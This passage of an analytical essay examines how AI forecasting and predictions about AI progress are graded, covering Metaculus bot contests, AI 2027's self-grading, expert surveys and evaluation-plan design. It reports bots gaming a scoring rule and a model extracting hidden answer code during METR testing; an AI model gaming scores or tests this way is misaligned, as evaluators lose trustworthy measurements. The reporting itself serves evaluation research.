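The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The table has no entry for autumn 2025. Metaculus held a bot tournament that season, but its series of comparisons with the Pros doesn't include it.

In mid-2025 the Pros were far ahead, and Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that Metaculus's Pros had led "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition, which fits most of the earlier seasons but not spring 2026.

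The spring interval is better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's p-values because it limits how large the remaining gap could be, making a Pro lead of more than about five points unlikely. The smaller change from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784), so it does not show that the bots were still gaining.

The result applies to a selected team, whereas a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros in summer. When Wilson ranked bots and Pros individually, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

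FutureEval also separates the effect of the language model from the effect of the system built around it. Metaculus runs 65 bots of its own, which use different language models with a nearly identical prompt. In spring 2025 the best of these came second among 96 bots, and a year later the best came 18th out of 173. Developers had evidently learned to get better forecasts from the same models by adding research steps and repeating forecasts.

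Some developers also learned to exploit the scoring. When a question asked for a quantity that can only be a whole number, such as Airbus's monthly deliveries, entrants were meant to submit a smooth distribution. A few bots instead put spikes of probability on the whole numbers and nothing in between. This raised their scores without any better knowledge of the subject, and people could not do it because they had to draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format for whole numbers when it discovers the problem. Its system also rejects numerical forecasts that lie almost entirely outside the allowed range, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst mistakes.

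### How an AI won the Metaculus Cup

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In the same summer, Metaculus's Pro Forecasters drew with the best bots or stayed slightly ahead. These results can both be right because the two contests have different entrants, questions and scoring.

The Cup is open to anyone, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, as the Hindustan Times notes. FutureEval's bots compete against ten people whom Metaculus picked for their forecasting records.

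The Cup also adds up points over the life of each question, so the most successful entrants are those whose forecasts stay closest to the truth for longest. A bot can answer every question promptly and revise its forecasts whenever news arrives, including at night. FutureEval compares forecasts only when the question closes and gives no credit for having been right early.

A bot's rank against people depends partly on how many questions those people answered. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. Nearly all the entrants it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions. Among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters, it was still 33rd, in the bottom half.

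Luck also matters more in the Cup. It has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, which says that every forecasting contest involves a lot of luck. With hundreds of entrants and so few questions, the winner need not be the most accurate forecaster, as Aldous's simulated tournaments showed. In the spring Cup, people took the top two places and an AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots were first, fourth and fifth in the summer Cup on 20 August, with about two weeks to go.

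The Cup's winner also did well elsewhere, though, so the win was not just luck. Jeffrey Liang, who spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot, also had the leading entry in an AI-only Metaculus contest with a $50,000 prize pool, presumably FutureEval's bot tournament. If so, the bot that beat everyone in the Cup was also among those that finished behind four Pros.

Prizes may have affected the human entrants' performance. Metaculus lets bots enter the Cup but not win prize money, and the human entrants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, a modest reward for four months of constant updating.

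The Cup supports the broader finding that the gap has closed. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close.

### The new superforecaster round

The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions that ask for quantiles. It does not appear to have published results from that round by early December.

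A new round would let people and current AI systems answer the same questions on the same day, so the Institute would no longer need to compare them indirectly through older models or past prices. Good Judgment expects little from a new round because, it argues, the human baseline will start to go out of date again if the Institute surveys people only once, as before. The company would prefer a continuing contest with regular updates, several question formats and topics that decision-makers nominate.

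The number of questions may matter as much as their age. The superforecasters' adjusted market score has a 95% interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016, and Cassi leads them by only 0.0047. If the two sides kept answering different questions, the human sample would have to grow from 57 resolved questions to roughly 700 to bring its margin of error down to the size of that lead. Fewer questions would be needed if both sides answered the same ones, because much of the luck would cancel out.

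These questions leave other kinds of forecasting untested. Clients often want to know how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that the Institute tried such conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the blog thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing an experiment to measure the gap.

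## Forecasts of AI progress that were written down and graded

Grading a forecast about AI requires measuring its subject at the deadline. This can be hard because researchers revise their benchmarks, companies change what they report, and new models can make a test too easy within a year. Several groups have nonetheless written down numerical forecasts of AI progress since 2022, and many of the deadlines have passed.

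The groups differ in what they fixed beforehand and in who graded the forecasts. The organisers of a survey for 2025 set the questions, and one organiser decided the outcomes. The *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute graded other people's forecasts, and OpenAI graded a prediction about its own model, GPT-4.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to predict the values of several measures at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to analyse the 421 responses. About three-quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

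Five questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench uses open-ended machine-learning problems, with a score of 0 for the starting code and 1 for a human expert's solution. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld uses everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath uses very hard mathematics problems.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
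|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast beat a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks and on revenue. It did worse on public concern, where it was off by 1.4 percentage points and a forecast of no change would have been off by about 0.2.

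The FrontierMath forecast combined predictions that were too low with predictions that were too high, and the result was almost exactly right. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best published score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% above it.

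Forecasting a published score also means forecasting what companies will publish. Some respondents gave low forecasts for Cybench because they expected AI companies to keep quiet about models that were good at hacking, but the companies published high scores.

Respondents could add 80% intervals to their forecasts. About 87% of the intervals for SWE-bench contained the outcome, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. But each question has only one outcome, so more than a hundred intervals on the same question amount to one test.

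### Starting values and categories that changed

The survey's organisers updated the starting values several weeks after launch, so early and late respondents worked from different information. On SWE-bench, the first respondents saw a best score of 55%, and later ones saw 71.7%. The median forecast of 88% missed by 7 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 26 points from the old value but only 9 from the new one, so the median forecast looks less impressive when compared with the new value. The organisers partly addressed this by also ranking the 138 people who answered before o3 separately from the 275 who answered after it.

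For FrontierMath, the starting value of about 24% for o3 came from OpenAI, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, which makes the rise during the year about 17 points. But o3 scored at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's own tests, so the best score rose by 22 points when both values come from Epoch AI.

OSWorld's maintainers rewrote most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth depend on live web pages, so scores from different months are hard to compare. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error. The RE-Bench outcome came from a run of Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Two other leading models might have scored higher, but nobody had tested them.

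The survey's starting figure for revenue was $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct year-end total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure. If respondents had applied the same multiple to the correct figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion. The outdated figure can therefore explain about 40% of the miss, and the rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year.

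Respondents also gave the probability that OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in each of four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and all three levels rose. The median for the fourth area, persuasion, was 40%, but the organisers voided that question after OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

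When there are only a few questions, voiding one can change the result. On the three that remained, the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. If the organisers had counted the missing category as a "no", the score would have been 0.23, slightly better than forecasting 50%. Voiding the question was reasonable, but the organisers should have set a rule for it beforehand. Respondents were also predicting how a company would judge its own products, which is different from predicting how dangerous the products would be.

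Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that he kept his name off the leaderboard because he had also entered the survey. Three of his colleagues who agreed to be named came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Most of the outcomes were published numbers, which limited the room for favouritism, but it would have been better for an outsider to decide the disputed cases. The organisers' new survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, and its questions resolve at the end of December.

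### AI 2027 and the 65% grade

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. The story includes numerical predictions. In February 2026, the group graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that progress on the numerical measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

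A pace of 100% means that a measure moved as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. That is 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or a pace of about 19%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion by October, but the scenario predicted this for June.

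The overall grade depends on how the team averages results like these. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. When the team first combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, the pace was between 58% and 66%. When it weighted all 15 predictions equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

These differences matter because the team uses the pace to redate the rest of the story. An event that the scenario places $m$ months after April 2025 moves to

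$$\text{April 2025} + \frac{m}{\text{pace}}$$

The scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after it.

| Pace | Leap begins | Leap ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average alone moves the end of the leap by about a year and a half. (The team also expects computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, and allowing for this pushed its own estimate back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.)

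The team preferred the category figure because it did not want computing power to dominate. The team is mainly uncertain about how capable an AI will be for a given amount of computing power, and benchmarks measure capability more directly. This reason is sensible, and the team published both sets of figures. But it gave the reason along with the results, so readers can't tell whether it would have chosen the same average if the category figure had been the higher of the two.

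### A faulty graph and a revised estimate

The grade also depends on which version of a prediction is used. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the coding tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. It calls this the model's "time horizon". The AI Futures Project had predicted how time horizons would grow at an 80% success rate. Measured growth was 66% of the pace on the graph the project originally shared. However, that graph contained an error, and measured growth was 104% of the pace on a typical curve from the forecasting model behind the scenario.

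The corrected curve is the better guide to whether the team's model of AI progress works. A test of the public forecast should use the graph as published, including the mistake, because that is the version outsiders saw before the results. METR had also changed its set of test tasks in the meantime, which required a further adjustment.

A revised estimate also affected the grading of "uplift", or how much AI speeds up research on AI software. Suppose a team estimates that uplift is 1.3 and predicts 1.6 by the end of the year. It later decides that uplift was really 1.1 at the start and has now reached 1.3. The team has made no progress measured from its original estimate, but measured from the revised one, uplift has risen by 0.2 of the predicted 0.3, a pace of 67%.

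After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomised trial in which software developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, then lowered its estimate of early-2025 uplift. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to its old estimate for the beginning of the year. A team member said on the blog Second Thoughts that the uplift item's grade of 17% was mostly due to this change rather than to slow growth. The project wrote on its own blog that the grade was arguably too harsh.

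The same exchange shows that a combined grade can hide opposite results. An 80% grade was the average of revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, and company valuation, which was behind, but a critic had read it as the result for revenue alone.

The team judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, but these predictions left more room for interpretation. One prediction was that there would be no unprompted incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed, and the team could not decide whether this counted as such an incident. The team also admitted that one long passage, about how developers train models, was already true at publication. A reader objected to the grade for the biological weapons prediction because Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out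 the need for stronger safeguards.

### Later grades on different measures

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and the method of averaging, and used 75% as a working figure. At 75%, the scenario's date for an AI that can replace a company's human programmers moves to mid-2027, and at 60% to early 2028.

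The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress sped up, because the list of graded predictions changed. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The team also left out the computing budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company for lack of data, and split the uplift estimate into public and internal versions. Dropping old items makes sense for estimating the current pace, but the two grades are no longer comparable. Grading the original list again as well would have shown how much of the rise came from changing the list.

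The team's biggest miss was its prediction of how much the public would care about AI. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase. The team thought public attention had clearly grown, and wondered whether it should have picked another measure. The team may be right, but forecasters are more likely to question a measure when it makes them look wrong.

The assessment changed again in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. If so, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. This surprised them too, because even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November.

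"Five months ahead" describes one measure at one company, so it doesn't replace the overall grade of 75%. Outsiders also can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks its models could complete grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* predicts. Both findings could be true, because METR's estimate rests on well-specified tests, while Naam's data come from everyday work, which is messier.

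It is also unclear how much an error in the scenario should count against the people who wrote it. Lifland's own median date for a superhuman AI programmer was 2030, about three years later than in the story, so AI progress could be slower than in *AI 2027* and still match what he expected. A scenario can't be given a Brier score because it describes a single path instead of giving probabilities, as a forecast does.

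### Other graders and other scales

Outside graders are not always stricter than the authors. Just over five months after *AI 2027* was published, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reported that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about one month late. But the predicted SWE-bench score of 85% had still not been reached at the end of December. Even a one-month delay is substantial over so short a period, since a development that was predicted to take four months and took five moved at 80% of the predicted pace.

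*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) gives more cautious grades to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AI that could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. The scorecard marks this prediction "open" because the deadline has not passed. It does not count AI revenue as a success, because Aschenbrenner's sketch implied about $100 billion a year and the most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. Revenue still grew faster than the AI Digest respondents had predicted; they underestimated it by almost half.

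The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded its own predictions since 2018. Of 69 predictions up to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This gives a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly correct ones. Publishing the failures is commendable, but the success rate is weak evidence of skill because predicting more likely events would raise it. Without probabilities or a baseline, readers cannot tell how difficult the predictions were.

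### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had separate forecasters and graders. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants debated one another and could revise their forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes, and the Institute scored the forecasts for those questions.

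The design addressed a problem that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had described a few months earlier. Ordinary tournaments are a poor fit for the largest risks, because feedback comes slowly and short-term events that stand in for long-term ones are hard to find. The Institute hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future well also agree about the distant future.

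Three of the AI questions were about the best scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). Another was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

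| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these numbers are the chances the forecasters gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred, they should be compared with 50% rather than 100%. A well-calibrated forecaster is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so this chance should average about 50% over many unrelated questions. Both groups averaged well below that, and the superforecasters were far below it on every question.

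The four questions are closely related, however. Language models improved faster than most people expected after 2022, and anyone who failed to foresee this would probably do badly on all four, so they are weaker evidence than four independent failures. Across all the resolved questions, not just these four, superforecasters and experts on their own subjects were about equally accurate.

The experts' advantage on AI might not reflect better judgement in general. They were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. For 2024, superforecasters had predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts had predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide removed directly from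 the air, superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year and experts 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual participants did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The Institute explains that these simple rules did well because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI benchmark questions alone.

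The hoped-for link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100 did not appear, with all correlations close to zero. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. This weakens the AI Futures Project's tentative argument that, because respondents were about right on benchmarks, their median date of 2030 for human-level AI might also be on track.

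The next large set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Making Bostrom the judge gives the question a definite answer, but forecasters then have to predict his opinion as well as the technology.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025, the Institute has surveyed a standing panel called LEAP about once a month, in a project planned to last three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy think tank staff. Repeated surveys let the Institute grade near-term forecasts before the distant ones resolve, and track how panelists change their minds.

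Some early forecasts became outdated almost at once. In late 2025, the panel's median expert forecast that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

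The experts clearly underestimated progress, but the size of the miss is less certain. A reader pointed out that the relevant set has only 15 problems, so each one solved adds almost 7 percentage points to a score. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems in total. The problem set also changes over time, and the Institute says the outcome can't now fall below 33%, even if later sets prove harder. Keeping the highest score from several small tests favours lucky results.

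The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Aigazine reports that the experts gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The resolution date may depend on the question's wording, because the institute that awards the prizes requires publication and a waiting period before it recognises a solution.

For questions with no clear outcome, LEAP sometimes uses intersubjective resolution, in which a forecast counts as correct if it matches what other people later say. Forecasters are then predicting opinions, but their answers are easy to mistake for the probability of an event. Suppose a forecaster thinks that rapid progress has a 30% chance and that everyone would recognise it. The share of panellists who later report rapid progress will be close to either 0% or 100%, so 30% is only a weighted average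 of the two. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers found a mistake of this kind, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its opening survey for the first time. It also asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, assuming that this happens this century. Because no one can grade those forecasts soon, the survey also asked about near-term growth in METR's time horizon, which should show much earlier whose expectations are too slow or too fast.

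### OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4

A company that trains a model can make a more technical forecast, because it can measure smaller versions first. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction that the company registered before it finished training GPT-4. The prediction was about GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems graded by running the model's code.

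OpenAI used models trained with up to 1,000 times less computing power than GPT-4. For each, it took the share of attempts that solved a problem, called the pass rate, and averaged the logarithm of this over many problems. It then fitted a curve:

$$-\text{average of } \ln(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha C^{-k}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used in training, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are constants estimated from the smaller models. Suppose the left side is 2.4 for a model trained with a thousandth of the final computing power, and halves with every tenfold increase. After three such increases it will be 0.3, so the typical pass rate will have risen from 9% to $e^{-0.3}$, or about 74%.

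The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how difficult they were for the smaller models. Its report shows that the prediction for the third-easiest group closely matched the result. The company says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

This did forecast a capability, and the formula left little room for reinterpretation. But it did not predict the headline HumanEval score, which averages the pass rates themselves and includes the hardest problems. If a model solves one problem every time and another 25% of the time, its ordinary average is 62.5%, while the average based on logarithms, which the forecast used, is 50%. A sudden new ability would also have been most visible on the hardest problems, which the forecast excluded.

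Outsiders could not check the registration because OpenAI revealed the prediction together with the result. Nor could they repeat the calculation, since OpenAI published neither the amount of computing power nor the size of the model. The report also warns that some abilities are hard to predict, and gives the example of a task on which several models had done worse as they grew larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

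OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Later developers have used similar methods, but public registration does not appear to have become normal practice. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the company used smaller models to forecast its largest model's score on a set of school science questions, and that the forecast was slightly too low. Like OpenAI, Meta published the forecast and the outcome together.

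Commercial secrecy is one likely reason, because a prediction made before training can reveal how much computing power a company plans to use and how good it expects the result to be. A sealed file with a published fingerprint, as in the financial bubble experiment, would keep the details secret until release.

Developers do make broader public predictions. In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", roughly a system more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one with intermediate steps would have been better. After Anthropic had made the forecast, an outside researcher therefore had to work out what would count as success and what should have happened along the way.

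## Writing an evaluation plan for predictions about advanced AI

A registered plan would have defined in advance what counted as success for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI". Hofman's template for predictive models covers the outcome, the metric and the baseline, but forecasts about AI need more entries because the metric may not remain usable.

An invented example shows how much the details matter. Suppose METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time, is 16 hours at the end of 2026. A trend baseline predicts three doublings over the next year, with an 80% range of two to four. A forecaster predicts four, with a range of three to five. The outcome is 3.5 doublings, or $16 \times 2^{3.5} \approx 181$ hours.

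### Doublings or hours

| | Baseline | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast in doublings | 3 | 4 |
| Miss in doublings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted interval score in doublings | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Median forecast in hours | 128 | 256 |
| 80% range in hours | 64 to 256 | 128 to 512 |
| Miss in hours | 53 | 75 |
| Weighted interval score in hours | 30.5 | 50.6 |

The forecaster and the baseline tie when scored in doublings, but the baseline wins when they are scored in hours, on both the size of the miss and the range score that epidemiologists use. The forecaster would have won in hours only if the outcome had passed about 211 hours, or 3.7 doublings.

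Forecasters have no incentive to misreport under either unit, because their median is the same point on both scales. An evaluator who chose the unit after seeing the result could therefore defend either choice, so the plan has to name the unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, like the degrees on a thermometer. If so, no fact about AI can settle whether the step from 16 to 32 hours equals the step from 128 to 256.

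Doublings suit the time horizon better, because its growth has been roughly exponential and its errors are proportional. One of its creators, in a post on its limits from METR (2026), puts the usual margin of error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. At that margin, a reading of 181 hours could reflect a true value anywhere from about 91 to 362 hours, or 2.5 to 4.5 doublings. One such reading can't show whether the baseline or the forecaster was closer to the truth, so the plan should also state how large a lead counts as a win.

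### A measure that runs out

The example starts at 16 hours because METR's measure becomes unreliable above that length. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning about higher figures. The task set has too few long tasks that leading models still fail. To add 50 new 32-hour tasks, an evaluator would need 3,200 hours of skilled work just to time two people on each.

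Other measures have ceilings too. Epoch AI calculated that the highest possible average on RE-Bench was about 1.82, yet some respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast higher averages. A measure that compares models with people can also stop working when the models do better at every level of spending, because the two are then never equal.

One answer is to name a successor in advance, such as the evaluator's next task set, and to link the two by testing some models on both. This link can be imprecise. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again (METR, 2026). GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while one version of GPT-4 had its time horizon fall by 57%. That fall is about 1.2 doublings, more than twice the miss in the invented example. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated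 the times for the rest.

If no successor appears, it is fairer to resolve the question as "at least 16 hours" than to void it, and to score the probability that each forecaster gave to that outcome. A measure is most likely to reach its ceiling when progress is fast, so voiding would remove the cases in which people who forecast fast progress were right. However, this method can't distinguish a forecast of 20 hours from one of 200.

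### Effort and computing

A model's score depends on how much its tester spends. Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks at $10 per task and 62% at $1,000, while model B solves 45% at $10 and 80% at $1,000. Which model is better then depends on the budget. A forecast that "the best model will solve 75%" is false at $10 per task and true at $1,000, and the forecaster may never have thought about the budget.

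In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) sets out several ways of dealing with this:

| What the plan could fix | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The score at a set budget | Understates models that keep improving with more spending |
| The score once extra spending stops helping | Some models may never reach that point |
| The cost of reaching a set score | Has no value for a model that never reaches the score |
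| The largest budget at which a model still matches a person with the same budget | Has no finite value once models win at every budget |

A fixed budget is the easiest to check, and it can keep a test useful for longer. METR quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) on one test because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon. But the limit then becomes part of the quantity being forecast, so raising it halfway through would look like progress in AI.

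For most forecasts, a sensible compromise is to register a small budget and a large one and report both scores. The plan should specify whether the limit is in dollars or tokens, since a dollar buys more computing as prices fall. It should count any experiments the model runs toward the limit. It should also require testers to tell each model its budget because, as METR points out, a person who expects to work for a week plans differently from one who has a day.

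The software used to run the model also affects its results. When METR moved to a different testing system, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. Keeping the software fixed makes results comparable across years, but may put later models built for other tools at a disadvantage. Letting developers use their own software avoids this problem but gives them more room to tune for the test.

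Testers also need a rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats. METR (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting faults in the test, in one case by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. Counting such runs as failures, METR's usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. A question about whether any model would reach 24 hours could have resolved either way, depending on the rule. METR considered none of the three figures robust, so the answer would have been doubtful even with a clear rule.

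### The trend baseline

"The existing trend" is not yet a baseline, because the trend depends on where the line starts and which version of the data it uses. METR's published doubling times give these forecasts for one year of growth from 16 hours:

| Models used for the trend | Task set | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Time horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Old | 196 days | 1.9 | 58 hours |
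| From 2023 | Old | 165 days | 2.2 | 74 hours |
| From 2023 | New | 131 days | 2.8 | 111 hours |
| From 2024 | Old | 109 days | 3.4 | 163 hours |
| From 2024 | New | 89 days | 4.1 | 278 hours |

The invented forecaster's four doublings are a bold prediction of acceleration when compared with the first line, but add nothing to the trend when compared with the last. An evaluator who chose the line after the outcome could make the forecaster look either far-sighted or redundant.

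The plan should contain the baseline's numbers, including its range, and the data file and formula that produced them. Whoever writes the plan still has to choose the trend's starting year. Registering two baselines, one based on a long trend and one on a recent trend, would show readers how much that choice matters, but the plan should name one of them as the main comparison.

### The resolver, the fallback and the log

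Several groups that forecast AI progress have graded their own forecasts or those of their colleagues. Outside resolvers are harder to find for AI than for most fields, because many of the people who understand the tests also publish forecasts, work for developers or have money in AI companies. A panel of three people who declare their interests could decide disputed cases and publish its reasons before anyone calculates the scores. The panel would still depend on whoever ran the tests for accurate results.

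The resolver may also find that no measurement exists. METR publishes results only for public models, has limited capacity and does not promise to cover every release. At one point its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. A question about "the best model" would then be about the best model METR had tested. The plan needs a closing date for releases, a later date for measurements, and a second source in case the first has no result. If the second source uses a different scale, it is better to register a conversion between the two or ask a separate question about each source.

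The log can follow the example of METR's page, which lists each new measurement by date. The page's entry for 3 March 2026 records the correction of a statistical mistake that had affected the results. A log for forecasts should also record who made each change, whether that person knew the outcome, and what every forecast would have scored without the change.

For the invented example, the main entries might be as follows.

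| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Longest 50% time horizon of any public model released by 31 December 2027 and measured by 31 March 2028 |
| Unit and metric | Doublings from 16 hours; weighted interval score; a lead under 0.1 counts as a tie |
| Test conditions | Named task set and software; six runs per task; one small and one large budget; cheating counts as failure |
| Baseline | Three doublings, 80% range two to four, with the data and formula attached |
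| Resolver | Three named people who have lodged no forecast and have no stake in a developer |
| Fallback | A named second laboratory using the same tasks; a result above the ceiling resolves as "at least" the ceiling |
| Changes | Public dated log, with scores under both the old and new rules |

The margin of 0.1 is arbitrary, as any margin would be, but setting it now prevents anyone from choosing one in 2028 to suit the results.

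### Outcomes that move together

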